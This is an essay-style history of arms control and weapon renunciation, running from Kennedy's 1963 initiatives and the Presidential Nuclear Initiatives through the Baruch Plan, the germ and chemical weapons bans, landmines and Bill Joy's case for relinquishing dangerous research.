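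The Soviet government let its newspapers print Kennedy's whole speech and turned off its radio jammers so that people could hear it. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days the two governments had agreed on a hotline. They could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete test ban would need, but on 25 July they and Britain agreed on a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*. In the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear explosives, and pulled some troops back from the front line in Central Europe. Bunn notes that the two sides consulted informally before these later steps but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them.

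The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it had almost worked too well. By autumn it had stalled. Etzioni, as quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, blames high public expectations, West German objections and the approaching presidential election. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer steps of its own, and Washington had to keep matching them or spoil the mood, which risked its control of the process. Bunn argues in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Etzioni overlooked further steps under President Lyndon Johnson.

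It is unclear how much Osgood influenced Kennedy. Bunn writes that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. Bidgood notes that the book is in the lists of Kennedy's papers, but a reader in Michigan had mailed him at least one copy, so its presence there proves little. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech.

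The steps calmed the rivalry and reduced fallout, but they did not slow the missile race. Testing continued underground, and the United States kept adding intercontinental missiles.

### The freeze campaign

In 1979 American peace groups were urging the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if the halt applied to both countries, as Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. She told Time that the proposal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral" (*Thinking About The Unthinkable*).

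Under a freeze, neither side has to stop first. Forsberg, in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, also argued that only a complete freeze would be easy to verify. If a treaty allows some new missiles, inspectors have to count them, but if it allows none, a single new missile proves cheating.

The nuclear freeze proposal attracted little notice until November 1980, when voters in three Massachusetts state senate districts backed it. In June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York against the arms race, the largest political demonstration in American history until then. History News Network puts public support for the freeze at 70 percent or more. By the end of 1982, 275 city governments and 12 state legislatures had endorsed it, and voters had approved it in nine of the ten states that voted on it that autumn. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983.

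Opponents of the nuclear freeze thought it would stop the race at the wrong moment. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it "a false answer to the very real problems of nuclear weapons". Forsberg believed the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a freeze would preserve a fair balance, but President Ronald Reagan believed the Soviet Union was ahead in important weapons. When the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted the deployment of SS-20 missiles in April 1985 and asked the United States to stop its own deployments in Europe, Reagan refused because he thought this would lock in a Soviet advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. People who agreed that the arms race was dangerous could still disagree about the freeze, depending on how they counted the weapons.

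### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87

Gorbachev's next initiative was a nearly pure case of unilateral restraint. On 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, to nearly 19 months, but the United States never joined. The White House said it needed tests to keep its weapons safe, reliable and effective, and first wanted better verification of two older test treaties. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests* (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had offered to accept on-site inspections.

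Western officials also doubted that Moscow had given up much by halting its tests. NATO believed, according to a newsletter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, that the Soviet Union had already finished the tests it needed for its two newest land-based missiles. According to an August 1986 American government analysis held by the Reagan Library, Gorbachev was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States, but he was also working hard to justify the halt to his own public.

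A secret Soviet document partly supports both observations. On 8 December 1986, seven senior officials, including the foreign minister, proposed resuming nuclear tests. They wrote in the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986) that the halt had been of "great importance in political terms". But the United States had tested 23 times during it, and they feared that continuing it might harm Soviet security. They recommended waiting until after the first American test of 1987 and then testing at about the old rate, to keep the goodwill they had gained. Both countries tested in February 1987.

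The simpler explanation for the American refusal to stop testing is that the government preferred testing by both sides to testing by neither, so proof that Moscow was sincere would not have changed its mind. An admirer of GRIT could instead say that Gorbachev broke its rules by repeatedly asking for one specific concession. The episode also suggests that it is hard to choose a first step. If the step gives up little, the rival dismisses it as propaganda, and if it gives up a lot, the state's own generals want to end it.

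### The cuts of 1991–92

The largest informal reductions began on 27 September 1991, a month after hardliners in Moscow had failed to overthrow Gorbachev. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and warheads for short-range missiles. It would also remove tactical weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. He took 450 Minuteman II missiles and all strategic bombers off alert and cancelled several weapons programmes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011). By the end of the next day, for the first time since 1957, the United States had no bombers armed and ready to take off within minutes.

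Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes the package as "unilateral-reciprocal" because the United States would act alone but challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Bush had telephoned Gorbachev beforehand and found him cautious but positive. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, president of the newly independent Russia, answered the next day. Later in 1992 the United States also stopped testing, six years after refusing to do so.

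These exchanges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, led the two countries to withdraw perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service, according to NTI. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) calculates that the whole American stockpile fell from more than 22,000 warheads to fewer than 12,000 during Bush's four years in office, though that drop includes weapons retired for other reasons.

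Bunn and Bidgood both count this as a success for GRIT. Like GRIT, it was public, unilateral and open to any comparable reply. But Bush began with a huge step instead of building up from a small one, because the situation had changed. The Soviet bloc in Eastern Europe had gone, so short-range weapons aimed at it had lost much of their purpose. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* explains that Bush also feared the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal. A treaty would probably have taken too long. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, recommend the same approach when formal talks are blocked, because a president can make such cuts without a vote in Congress.

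This approach was fast, but the promises were not legally binding and included no means of checking them. NTI says it is therefore difficult to establish whether each side complied, or whether it still intends to. Inspectors can watch a country destroy a missile under a treaty, but nobody outside Russia could confirm how many nuclear artillery shells it had destroyed, or notice if it stopped halfway. A state that later suspects its rival of keeping some cannot demand an inspection or cite a treaty violation.

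### Trust, exhaustion or new leaders

American politicians drew opposite lessons from the end of the Cold War arms race. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," Bush said in 1992, crediting "peace through strength". On this view, Reagan's arms build-up of the 1980s left the Soviet Union unable to compete. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has made a similar argument. Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two of his senior advisers denied that American strength had overawed them, and that Reagan-era officials admitted in interviews that they had listened to their critics.

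There is good evidence that the freeze campaign worried the White House. In 1982 the administration set up a group to counter the movement's influence on public opinion. The Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* describes declassified memos in which the national security adviser, William Clark, worried about an "accelerating growth of anti-nuclear sentiment". Also in 1982, Reagan began to say that a nuclear war could not be won. According to History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?*, Gorbachev said his new thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups and of movements of physicians and scientists.

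The nuclear freeze campaign never won a freeze. Reagan rejected Gorbachev's offer of a mutual halt to nuclear testing, one of the three activities Forsberg had wanted halted. Several of the writers who credit the movement also belonged to it. The movement probably changed American leaders' rhetoric and made them more willing to negotiate, more than it changed what they built.

The dates do not fit the build-up explanation well. American spending rose sharply from 1981, but the large Soviet concessions came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. Its defenders can answer that the Soviet leadership chose a reformer because the economy was failing, and that is hard to disprove. Even so, the seven officials who wanted to resume testing in 1986 did not mention money.

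Tuomas Forsberg argues in *Power, interests and trust* (1999) that changes in power and interests cannot fully explain why trust grew between the two sides in the Cold War. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) accepts that Gorbachev's use of GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension reduction) helped to end the military confrontation, but adds that the Cold War was about more than a military balance. Lebow, in *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective* (1999), thinks that focusing only on Gorbachev is too narrow, because the conflict had been changing long before him.

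The cases suggest that steps help most when both governments already share an interest. In 1963 neither government had collapsed or changed its leader, but the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both. In 1991 both had reason to fear losing control of Soviet warheads. In 1986 a Soviet reformer kept up a public initiative for well over a year, but it failed because the United States wanted to keep testing. New leaders and weaker economies can create a shared interest, and steps then let the two sides act on it before they trust each other enough to sign a treaty. The biggest cuts also came with the biggest political change, which is a reason not to give Osgood's method most of the credit.

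### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to these limits for another year, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. That would be a purely political promise, like those of 1991.

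Restraint on nuclear testing is also fragile, because the 1996 test-ban treaty has never entered into force. The Russian-language broadcaster RTVI reported that President Donald Trump said in late October 2025 he had ordered the Pentagon to start nuclear testing immediately, and that his vice president argued the weapons needed occasional tests to make sure they worked. Reagan's White House gave much the same reason for testing in 1986.

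On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, the first summit of all three countries' leaders. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and committed to no cuts. (Trump and Xi separately agreed to work on joint guardrails for AI.) In a Reuters interview carried by The Straits Times as *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, Trump said he loved the idea of limiting nuclear arms but called it "a very hard thing for me as a president to do".

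According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limits, but the United States wants China in the talks now because the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. At the summit, Xi called for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons and proposed a channel for communicating in a crisis. China has refused three-way arms talks since 2019 and instead suggests that the nuclear powers promise not to use the weapons first, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026).

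Osgood designed GRIT for two rivals, and it is harder to use with three. If the United States cuts its forces to reassure China, it also has to consider how its remaining forces compare with Russia's. Small steps are still possible. In 2023 Bunn suggested that the United States take some of its missiles off alert, open its uranium enrichment plants to inspection, or let Russian or Chinese experts observe its experiments on existing warheads. The United States had already tried one such step by promising not to conduct missile tests that destroy satellites and scatter debris. Scores of countries had followed by the time Bunn wrote, but Russia and China had not.

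## What happened when states renounced a weapon?

The cuts of 1991–92 left Washington and Moscow with thousands of nuclear weapons each. Giving up a whole kind of weapon is a bigger step. The United States offered to give up the atomic bomb in 1946, when no other country had one.

### The plan to hand over the atomic bomb

In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two officials who led the work. The consultants first looked for a way to inspect each country's nuclear plants, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail.

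Their main reason was that developing nuclear power involves much the same work as making bombs, so a country's neighbours would have to trust what it said it was doing. One uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to understand the technology as well as the people they were watching did, and few scientists that good would want to spend their careers checking other people's work. Mutual suspicion would also give each country a reason to cheat.

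The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control all the uranium and thorium worth mining, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make material for a bomb. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and, in time, power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority. This would make cheating much easier to spot, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. (Randall Forsberg later made a similar argument for a complete nuclear freeze.) The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no one country could seize most of them if the system collapsed.

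Part of the plan relied on "denaturing" the leased fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is not really possible.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

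Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to OSTI's *international control*, an American government history, he wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. His plan gave the United States three months after the treaty took effect to destroy its bombs.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first open its territory to a uranium survey, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that his government wanted to see the Soviet Union's only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, before deciding whether to continue the game. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could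 check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have solved this, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed to Stalin a threat to his state. They consider the dispute over the veto less important, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty was war, and a veto could not stop the other powers from going to war.

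In December 1946 the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the Soviet abstention ended the plan's chances, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Probably neither government wanted a deal on terms the other could accept. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Holloway shows that Stalin followed the talks closely and, in November 1946, approved a proposal for international inspection after the Americans attacked the Soviet position for lacking one. But Holloway thinks Stalin's aim was to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many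 American officials wanted to keep theirs to offset the larger Soviet army, and expected the monopoly, which ended in August 1949, to last for years.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet test set off a secret argument in Washington about how to respond. Lewis Strauss, a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission, called for an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer. They met on the last weekend of October, and all eight members present advised against an all-out effort.

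The committee objected to the size of the Super, not to nuclear weapons in general. The same report urged the government to study ways of making more bomb material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Once the Super's designers had worked out how to ignite it, they could make it as powerful as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. It would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, so any use would kill enormous numbers of civilians. The committee thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of success within five years, but noted that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

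The members disagreed about what to do instead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever anyone else did. They hoped its example would help limit war, and thought American atomic bombs could be an adequate response to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed that the United States invite other countries to make a mutual pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country that broke it would eventually have to test its bomb, and others would probably detect the explosion from outside its borders.

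Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former adviser, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers nodded, he said there was no choice. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had already talked to Oppenheimer and could not see why Stalin would follow an American example. Bundy agreed, and thought Truman chose correctly between the two options in front of him, going ahead or renouncing the bomb unilaterally.

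Nobody had shown Truman the third option. Bundy argues that Fermi and Rabi's pledge was very close to a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, which would have let both countries continue their theoretical work without putting foreigners on Soviet soil. The United States would have known if Stalin had cheated. But the advisers kept their report secret, as they had promised, while supporters of the bomb lobbied the Pentagon and Congress. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further.

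Stalin might well have refused the offer. Soviet work was already under way, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov had suggested a design for a hydrogen bomb in 1948. "No one asked whether or not I wanted to take part," he recalled, as quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*. Still, the United States would have risked little by asking. The physicist Herbert York, whom Bundy cites, compared the two programmes and found that the Americans could have waited for the first Soviet test and still caught up in time, protected meanwhile by a far larger stock of atomic bombs. Bundy accepts this on technical grounds but doubts that any president could have survived politically if the Soviet Union had got the hydrogen bomb first.

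Strauss believed the margin had been terrifyingly small, because the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, less than a year after the Americans. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) puts the real gap at three years, since the 1953 device was a big boosted fission bomb and the Soviet Union did not test a design like the American one until 1955. The longer gap supports York, but the 1953 device also shows a problem with the proposed ban. A boosted bomb uses some fusion to strengthen a fission explosion, and the General Advisory Committee wanted the United States to develop one. The two governments would have had to agree on what separated a boosted bomb from a hydrogen bomb.

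### Nixon gives up germ weapons

Twenty years later the United States renounced biological weapons, which it already had. Its army had worked on them since the Second World War, and *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the programme, pledging that the United States would never use biological weapons, even in retaliation, and would limit its research to defences such as vaccines.

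In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) justified the decision by saying that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including epidemics that might spread around the world. In a written statement the same day, he added that the decision would not leave the country open to surprise by a less restrained enemy.

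Nixon's advisers also had more practical reasons for renouncing biological weapons. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, argued that biological weapons were against a superpower's interests, because if American scientists perfected a cheap way to kill whole cities, countries that could never afford a nuclear arsenal could copy it. The government was also under pressure over chemical weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism abroad. Renouncing biological weapons let the government answer some of that criticism without giving up anything the army was using.

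This required separating two kinds of weapon that diplomats had always discussed together. In the order he issued that day, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), Nixon told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare". The United States kept its chemical weapons and promised only that it would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating ones. In February 1970 it extended the biological ban to toxins, the poisons that living things make. It destroyed its whole biological stockpile over the next three years.

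Other governments responded to Nixon's announcement. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, but only Canada had supported it before Nixon did. According to United Nations records of the debate, the Soviet Union and its allies wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. In 1971 they accepted a separate biological treaty, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon had also meant his announcement to help the convention and the Geneva Protocol through the Senate, but the Office of the Historian notes that the Senate approved neither during his first term. The United States joined both in 1975.

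The Biological Weapons Convention gave its members nine months to destroy their weapons or turn them to peaceful purposes, but it set up no inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the Soviet leadership that the new science of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. The government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, to work alongside the military laboratories. By the 1980s tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, which developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The cover story was plausible because making vaccines requires many of the same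 germs and much of the same equipment as making biological weapons.

The first sign came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a leak from a weapons plant but could not prove it. Meselson, who had argued for the renunciation in 1969, thought the meat story might be true. A team he led to the city in 1992 found that most of the victims had been living or working in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound on the same day.

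By then a defector had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a project far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. Britain and the United States took the matter up privately with Gorbachev, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention. Later that year Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and supplied more detail. The violation had gone on for some twenty years, and the convention itself had done nothing to reveal it. (Its members later negotiated an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.)

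Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff found evidence that the United States had used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of secret work on biological weapons.

The renunciation failed to get the Soviet Union to stop, although it looked like a success for two decades. Destroying a stockpile is about as strong a signal as a government can send, but a rival can always suppose there is another one elsewhere. It is much less clear that the renunciation caused the Soviet build-up. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and Ovchinnikov's argument about genetic engineering would have appealed to its generals anyway.

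The renunciation did better by Meselson's standard, which was whether it kept a cheap weapon from spreading. Iraq and South Africa had biological programmes in the 1980s, but few other countries are known to have built one since 1972, and no state has openly claimed a right to these weapons. The United States also lost little by its restraint. It never faced a Soviet biological attack, and it had nuclear weapons to deter one. Bill Joy cited the 1969 decision in 2000 as a precedent for relinquishing whole technologies, but it is a poor guide for a state thinking of giving up a weapon it depends on, because the United States could easily do without biological weapons.

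### Chemical weapons after 1993

Chemical weapons took longer to ban than biological ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in 1997. It has deadlines and routine inspections, which the biological convention lacks. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. They were supposed to destroy it all within ten years, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States, the last to finish, in July 2023.

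The two largest owners of chemical weapons had lost interest in them before they signed. Gas does much less harm to troops with masks and protective suits than to civilians, the old shells were dangerous to store, and both countries had nuclear weapons. In 1990 they had agreed with each other to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks.

Syria's government kept using chemical weapons after it renounced them. In August 2013, when Syria was still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under a deal between Washington and Moscow, Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces later dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns, and in April 2017 they used sarin again, in Khan Shaykhun. Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or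 made more. It could keep chlorine openly because every country needs it to purify water, and the convention bans such chemicals only when someone intends to use them as weapons.

International investigators blamed the Syrian government for several of these attacks. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of their inquiry. Baruch had feared that the veto would protect violators in this way. His critics were also partly right, because the United States bombed Syria without the Security Council's permission in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018. Neither bombing permanently ended the use of chlorine.

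Russia seems to have kept a small chemical weapons capability. In March 2018, less than six months after inspectors confirmed it had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has got rid of the stockpiles armies would need for gas warfare on the scale of the First World War, but it has been much less effective against governments that want small amounts to use against civilians or exiles.

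### Blinding lasers and landmines

In the early 1990s several countries were working on lasers that could burn a soldier's retina from a distance. The US Army was developing one to fit on a rifle, and a Chinese company displayed another at arms fairs in 1995. The International Committee of the Red Cross had been warning about such weapons for years, and Human Rights Watch publicised the American projects. The Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban in September 1995. The next month governments adopted a protocol banning laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The United States then cancelled the rifle laser.

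States agreed to the ban largely because of its wording. Armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, which can damage eyes but aren't designed to. They could also keep dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. The United States, Russia and China have all joined, and no army has used blinding lasers on any large scale. The American and Chinese projects show that somebody wanted such a weapon, though a sceptic can reply that armies had little use for blinding soldiers they could already shoot. The ban came before any army relied on the weapon.

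Anti-personnel landmines were already in use all over the world when campaigners set out to ban them. Talks that required every major military power to agree had produced only weak limits, so Canada invited governments willing to accept a complete ban to negotiate one without the rest. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined.

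Even so, the ban changed a great deal. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the open international trade in them has almost stopped. Recorded annual deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments argued that they had long borders to defend and small armies, and that Russia, which is not bound by the ban, had laid mines across much of Ukraine. Critics answered that mines kill civilians for decades after a war. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Ukraine, also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no clause allowing this. A member must give six months'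 notice to withdraw, and if it is at war when the notice expires, it remains bound until the war ends.

### What makes a ban last

The CNAS study of past arms control argues that states want a ban when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, and that a ban can work if they can define what it covers and trust one another to comply. Other scholars stress public stigma and the consent of the great powers. Some of these conditions fit the cases better than others.

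| Weapon | Its value to the states concerned | Did the United States, Russia and China all join a ban? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and hydrogen bombs | Very high | No ban agreed in 1946 or 1950 | Both superpowers built them |
| Biological weapons | Low for Washington, high for Moscow | Yes | The United States stopped and the Soviet Union expanded |
| Chemical weapons | Low for the great powers, higher for Syria's government | Yes | Declared stockpiles destroyed, smaller attacks continued |
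| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | No large-scale use |
| Anti-personnel mines | Moderate, then higher near Russia | None of them | Most states gave them up, and five later withdrew |

Low military value explains more of these cases than any other factor. It fits the success with lasers and the failure with nuclear weapons, and it explains why the two superpowers gave up gas but Syria did not. But judgments of military value differ between states and change over time. American and Soviet officials drew opposite conclusions about the same germs, and Finland joined the landmine ban in 2012 but reversed its position in 2025. The reasoning can also be circular, because it is easy to decide that a weapon was useless after everyone has given it up. The people who had spent 25 years on the American germ programme did not consider it useless.

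Horror and stigma are weaker restraints. Fermi and Rabi described the hydrogen bomb in horrifying terms, but Truman approved it because he thought the Soviet Union would build one. Stigma can make a government hide a weapon, but the government may still use it. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons and Syria denied using gas, so neither could openly train its army to use such weapons or threaten anyone with them.

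Clear definitions seem to help most with weapons that have no civilian counterpart. Anti-personnel mines are easy to recognise, and the five countries that wanted them again left the mine ban treaty openly, with months of warning. The Soviet Union could stay in the biological weapons convention and cheat, partly because outsiders could not tell a weapons plant from a vaccine factory. The protocol on lasers is an exception. It bans a few lasers based on what their designers intended and allows many others, and it has held because armies could keep the lasers they cared about.

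Great powers' support for a weapons ban matters less than it might seem. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all joined the biological weapons convention, yet the Soviet Union ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. Countries from Canada to South Africa destroyed their landmine stockpiles under the landmine ban, even though the United States, China and Russia never joined it. The ban was weakest among the neighbours of a great power that had refused to join, because they had to plan for a war in which only the other side would lay mines.

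## Should dangerous research be relinquished?

The bans described so far covered weapons that armies already had or that designers were trying to build. In April 2000, Bill Joy proposed stopping much earlier, at the research itself. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in Wired magazine, asked readers to consider giving up parts of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics while there was still time. Joy was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped to write software that carried much of the early internet.

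### Joy's argument

Joy used "nanotechnology" mainly to mean molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products with machines that place molecules precisely. Eric Drexler had described such machines, which he called assemblers, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Joy used "robotics" to mean machines as intelligent as people, which he thought would soon be able to make improved copies of themselves.

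Joy thought all three technologies were dangerous in a new way because their products could multiply. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ or a stray assembler could make more of itself, so one accident or one attacker might do almost unlimited harm. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. The new technologies would need little besides knowledge, so Joy expected them to put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Companies were also developing them for sale, and since each step would be sensible and most of the products useful, nobody would have an obvious reason to stop.

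Joy thought an arms race in these technologies might be the greatest risk of all, because arms races are so hard to end. The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb out of fear of Germany kept going after Germany surrendered. But Joy thought the United States still had a choice because, unlike in the 1940s, it was not at war with an implacable enemy.

Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. People could move into space, but most of them would have to stay behind, or they could build shields. Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system for the living world, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones. Joy replied that such a system might attack the living world itself, as a disordered immune system attacks the body. He believed that shields against engineered germs and robots had similar problems. In his view, they would not be ready in time, and developing them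 would be at least as dangerous as the original threat. He concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, which he defined as limiting dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy recognized that relinquishment would have to be verified. He wanted verification like that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open their work to inspection, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they would suffer greatly for it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 as a precedent.

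Joy never specified exactly what to give up. He approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A and wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies, but his reasoning seemed to apply to whole fields. *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) cites press reports that Joy qualified his proposal in October 2000. But a few months later, Joy suggested that scientists should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child with incurable cancer. Most replies attack the broad version of his proposal.

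### Grey goo

Joy took his most frightening example from Drexler, who had warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. People in the field called this the grey goo problem. The fear comes from repeated doubling. If a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram copied itself every hour, and so did its descendants, after 100 hours they would weigh about 1.3 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of everything alive.

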